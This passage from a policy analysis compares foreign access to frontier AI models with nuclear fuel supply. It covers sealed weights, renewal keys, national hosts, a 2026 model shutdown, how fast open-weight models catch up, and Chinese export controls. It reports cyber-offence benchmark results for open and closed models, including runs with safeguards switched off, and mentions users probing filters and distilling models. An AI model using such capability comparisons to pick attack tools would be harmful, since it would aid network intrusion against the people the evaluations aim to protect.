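The longer a key lasts, the more assurance the host gets and the less control the provider keeps. A one-day key gives the provider almost as much control as an API, while a ten-year key gives the host a secure supply but leaves the provider little power to respond to misuse. With a 30-day key, a host that began attacking computer networks on the first day could continue for about a month before the model stopped.

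The parties could also split the renewal key among the provider, the host government and a neutral body, so that any two of them could renew together. The provider couldn't cut off the host without the neutral body's agreement, and the host couldn't keep the model running alone. This resembles the international fuel bank, where a third party decides whether a country qualifies for supply. But a government that fears an attack might not want to wait for a neutral body's decision.

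The provider also can no longer see how people use the model. It can include filters in the sealed software, but without access to the logs, it can't notice someone trying hundreds of ways to get past those filters. The treaty for the American centrifuge plants suggests a compromise. The provider and host could agree in advance on a short list of data that may leave the machine, such as the number and type of blocked requests, and a reviewer on the host's side could check each report before releasing it. The provider would learn less than it would from full logs, and it would have to trust the host not to suppress the reports.

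Sealing the weights also does not prevent distillation. At the speed estimated earlier for a model the size of Inkling, 758 H100 chips could produce as many tokens in about four days as Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude in three months. A provider would therefore want usage limits inside the sealed software, or at least a count of the tokens each machine produces.

### Licensed national hosts

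A provider could license one company in each country to run a sealed copy under local supervision. The host would have its own machines, as the nuclear fuel company Orano does in France, while the provider kept the design. Other nuclear arrangements divide control differently.

Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk gives foreign members the least access to the technology. Members can together buy up to 49% of a company that stores and processes enriched uranium, according to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009), but the centrifuges are in a separate plant that Russia owns. An AI company could similarly sell a country a guaranteed share of the capacity in a data centre that the company owns. This is the safest arrangement for the weights, but the provider could make strategic decisions alone, as Russia can at Angarsk because of its majority stake.

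In 2007, Germany proposed a uranium enrichment plant that no single country would control. A host state would donate the land and give the International Atomic Energy Agency sovereign rights over it. A group of other countries would own the plant, none with a majority, and an existing supplier would install black-box centrifuges. For AI, this would mean running a sealed model on territory controlled by an international body, so that neither the host nor the provider's government could easily take over the site. Glaser judged the black-box approach workable but doubted that the companies and governments with the technology would support the project, and nobody has built such a plant.

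Countries could instead become partners. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which allies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites. Partners would have a stronger claim to the model than customers would, but Urenco's experience shows that one partner may later want to use it for purposes the others didn't plan for.

In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) found that the founding treaties would not prevent Britain from using the centrifuges in a separate military plant. The other governments have no explicit treaty power to refuse, although they could block the supply through their influence over ETC's owners. The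 Dutch government has already supported the request. An AI partnership would need to agree on military use before its members received the weights.

Some countries may not want a sealed system on any terms. When the United States proposed in 2008 to require black-box supply for enrichment exports, Canada objected because it hoped to buy centrifuges and improve them over time to compete in the world market. A national AI host might likewise want to study and modify its model. The provider could allow fine-tuning inside the sealed system, which would help the host adapt the model to its language or laws, but the host would learn little about building a successor. Unlike centrifuges, which can run for decades, a leading model may fall behind within a year, so the host would soon need a newer sealed model from the same provider.

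## Do countries accept dependence on a service that can be switched off?

Most power reactors run for one to two years on a load of fuel, and a utility can keep more in storage, so it has time to look for another supplier if deliveries stop. A company that relies on a hosted model has no such reserve, because it can't store answers to questions that haven't come up yet. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, some customers lost the models partway through a task.

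In nuclear trade, customers are more willing to go without their own enrichment plants if supply is reliable, and withholding the technology works only if nobody else offers it. After American supply became uncertain, Brazil had to negotiate with West Germany for enrichment technology. A customer who loses faith in an American AI company can download a Chinese model the same day, so reliable supply and the absence of other suppliers are harder to separate in AI.

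Woodward and Rogoyski compare hosted models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. That risk led Europe to build Galileo despite its long alliance with Washington, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The United States has already cut off its allies' access to AI once.

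### Speeches and spending

Politicians reacted to the shutdown within days. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Nolan (2026) collected other responses in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

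Companies were worried too. *Anthropic’s US-ordered shutdown of foreign model access jolts European executives* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a Fortune article, describes executives as more troubled by learning that a foreign government could cut off, without warning or appeal, systems they used every day than by the dispute.

There is less evidence that governments committed money because of the shutdown. The European Commission's main response to technological dependence, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, came out on June 3, nine days before Lutnick's letter. It aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra,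 who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, similarly argued from France that Europe has plenty of plans and rhetoric but lacks the technology to match.

Britain's spending is more concrete, though it also started earlier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the government committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and capacity had grown from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) by early 2026. In April the government launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI firms. A hardware plan published in June includes £750 million for a national supercomputer. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

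India has concentrated on using AI rather than competing with the leading developers. It supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, and is getting a supercomputer built with American chips and money from the United Arab Emirates. In February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Many Indian companies also build on open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so India is exposed to decisions in both Washington and Beijing.

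The largest spender is the UAE, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. In return for American chips, it accepted export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. In a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. A new data centre at home often replaces dependence on an American cloud company with dependence on an American chip company.

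These governments dislike their dependence, but none of the programmes above would end it. The shutdown seems to have strengthened the case for plans they already had.

### What a country can buy or build

Woodward and Rogoyski set out several ways for a country to protect itself. The table gives their rough costs where they have one.

| Option | Rough cost | What it protects against | What remains exposed |
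|---|---|---|---|
| A guarantee of access from the supplier's government | Mainly diplomatic effort | Sudden cutoffs by a friendly country | A later government may break the promise |
| Domestic machines for running models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a remote service | The country still needs weights and imported chips |
| An open-weight model adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per model, plus machines to run it | Loss of a closed model | The model is weaker, and its developer may not publish the next one |
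| Computing power shared among several countries | Varies; the EU's programme aims to raise €200 billion | High costs for each member | Members may disagree about who gets priority |
| Its own leading model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus a cluster costing $3–5 billion | Dependence on foreign developers | Chips are still imported, and costs keep rising |

A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, so the smallest recommended system would cost $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy 30 to 50 of them. That seems enough to keep essential government services running, but not to replace ChatGPT for a whole country.

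The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that caught up would have to spend much more each year to keep up. Better algorithms help countries content to follow, because they halve the computation needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching today's best model in two years would take about an eighth as much computation, but the leaders would have better models by then.

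A government could afford a national enrichment plant simply for security, because even an inefficient one adds little to the cost of nuclear power. Most countries can't afford a leading AI model of their own, so they may go without one however unreliable the foreign supply becomes. Their continued dependence would therefore not show that they trust their suppliers.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They say organisations should store that model's weights themselves and regularly practise switching to it. Much routine security work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need the best model. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told the country's security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers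 and keep operational control of their systems.

### How good is the outside supplier?

The fallback is only as good as the best model available for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model shortly before the company published its weights. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how far it gets towards taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

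The other test was a 32-step attack on the weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which overlaps with the plausible range for the best closed models. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench scores are better evidence of a gap than the success rate.

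The evaluators ran only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. No one was defending the network. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. An attacker with an ordinary account gets a filtered version of the American models but can use Kimi K3's full ability, so the practical gap for attackers is smaller than the gap in scores.

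Better open-weight models have appeared since. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and Amazon released those of Ergo on December 1, so not every alternative to a closed American model comes from China. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with a model anyone can download. This cut the model's score on the company's own test from 90.5% to 81.0%, which is still higher than its predecessor's. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

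### How long does denial keep an ability scarce?

Researchers estimate how far closed models lead by finding the earliest closed model that matches a given open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this with a general index of ability and counted the days between releases. CAISI, the American partner in the Kimi K3 evaluation, compared GLM-5.2 with particular closed models, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did the same for hacking.

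| Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, early 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by December 3 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | About 6 | Raschka |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

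By these figures, even if Fable 5 had been permanently banned, foreign users would have had a model of similar general ability within about five months of its release. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's release, the model matched Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, on Raschka's index. If hacking ability takes six or seven months to spread, foreign users would have had a model with similar hacking ability by December 2026 or January 2027.

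The American lead over Chinese models may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and finding American models harder to distil. On another index, which recently changed its methods, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and K3.1 Pro scores 47. A nine-month lead would have kept Fable 5's hacking ability scarce until about March 2027.

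Denying foreigners a closed model probably delays their access to equivalent general abilities by two to six months and to equivalent hacking abilities by four to nine. The estimate assumes that they can't use any comparable closed model either. The June order covered only Anthropic, so foreign customers could turn to OpenAI or Google immediately.

### Is a few months worth having?

Critics argue that restricting access does more harm than good. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody monitors them. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees used banned AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because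 neither case involves customers who have lost a hosted model. But it fits the history of encryption in the 1990s. American export controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

The United States could also lose influence. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Once a foreign customer leaves, the provider can no longer monitor it.

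Supporters of restriction can reply that even a few months help defenders. AISI calls closed models' lead a "preparation time" when people with access to the best models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski add that controls that eventually fail can make a real difference in the meantime.

The reply is convincing only if defenders can use the model while attackers can't. In June the order kept Fable 5 from British hospitals as well as Chinese hackers, so it gave British defenders no extra time to prepare. The exemption two weeks later helped approved American organisations. A narrower restriction would let vetted defenders in allied countries, such as national cybersecurity agencies and power companies, keep using the model while limiting everyone else's access for a few months. This would also give those countries less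 reason to look for another supplier.

### China's proposed controls

A country that relies on Chinese open-weight models as insurance needs Beijing to keep allowing the release of new ones. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones.

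On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026), the controls would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data", a category tied to national security and public safety, and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists a further threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in the American Diffusion Rule.

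China's draft also treats a model's answers differently from its weights, much as the Diffusion Rule did, which the United States adopted in January 2025 and then abandoned. Putting a covered model on machines abroad would count as an export, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that access through an API would not.

The proposal may not block open-weight models. Material already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering covered exports immediately, before the rules were final. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported that two developers had completed the process within a week. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's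 weights less than three weeks after the announcement, although the model is well above the size threshold.

Beijing also has reasons to keep publishing open models. Semafor noted that restrictions would undercut China's offer of these models as a development tool for poorer countries. In July, 29 countries founded a Shanghai-based AI organisation that aims to help them build infrastructure and skills. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) doubts that the commitment to open weights is as durable as Chinese developers believe.

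If China started refusing licences, American controls would work better because customers would have fewer alternatives. Customers would also have less protection against a cutoff, since both leading countries would mainly sell a service they could withdraw. Existing downloads would still work, but they would fall further behind with each new generation of closed models.

### Guarantees modelled on nuclear fuel

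Nuclear suppliers have tried to reassure customers with long contracts, government promises and an international fuel bank. Each has a possible counterpart in AI, and the three would solve different problems.

A contract could require the provider to give notice before withdrawing a model and to help the customer move to another. This would help when a provider retires a model or changes its business, but it would not have helped in June, because Anthropic couldn't promise to ignore a government order. To cover that case, the government itself would have to promise notice, perhaps 30 days for allied customers, with an exception for emergencies. Officials would then have to justify each use of the exception, but they would probably have used it for Fable 5.

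The best protection against arbitrary cutoffs would be an agreement between governments. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if a supplier breaks its commitments. Clear grounds for refusal would help avoid another dispute like the one over India's Tarapur reactors. A later Congress or president could still override the agreement. But some AI customers have more bargaining power than nuclear fuel importers usually do. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips, so their governments could ask for firm guarantees in return for continued supply. Kenya, which hosts geothermal-powered data centres, has much less to offer.

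Several countries could join the same agreement and have an independent body decide whether a cutoff met the agreed criteria. That would make it harder for one government to punish a customer over an unrelated dispute. But the supplying country would have to accept an outside judgment about its own national security, and the United States seems unlikely to do so for its most capable models.

A shared reserve of computing power would let hospitals and utilities across a region run their fallback models after a sudden cutoff, and it would cost less than building a separate reserve in each country. The members would need to agree in advance whose systems would run first, because a cutoff would probably affect all of them at once.

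To restore a closed model, though, the reserve would need both chips and a sealed copy of the weights that members could use only if supply stopped. Uranium in a fuel bank keeps for decades, but at the current pace of AI progress, a sealed copy more than about six months old would offer little that members couldn't download for free, so the provider would have to keep replacing it. A reserve of open-weight models could run without any provider's cooperation, but its models would be a few months behind the best closed ones.
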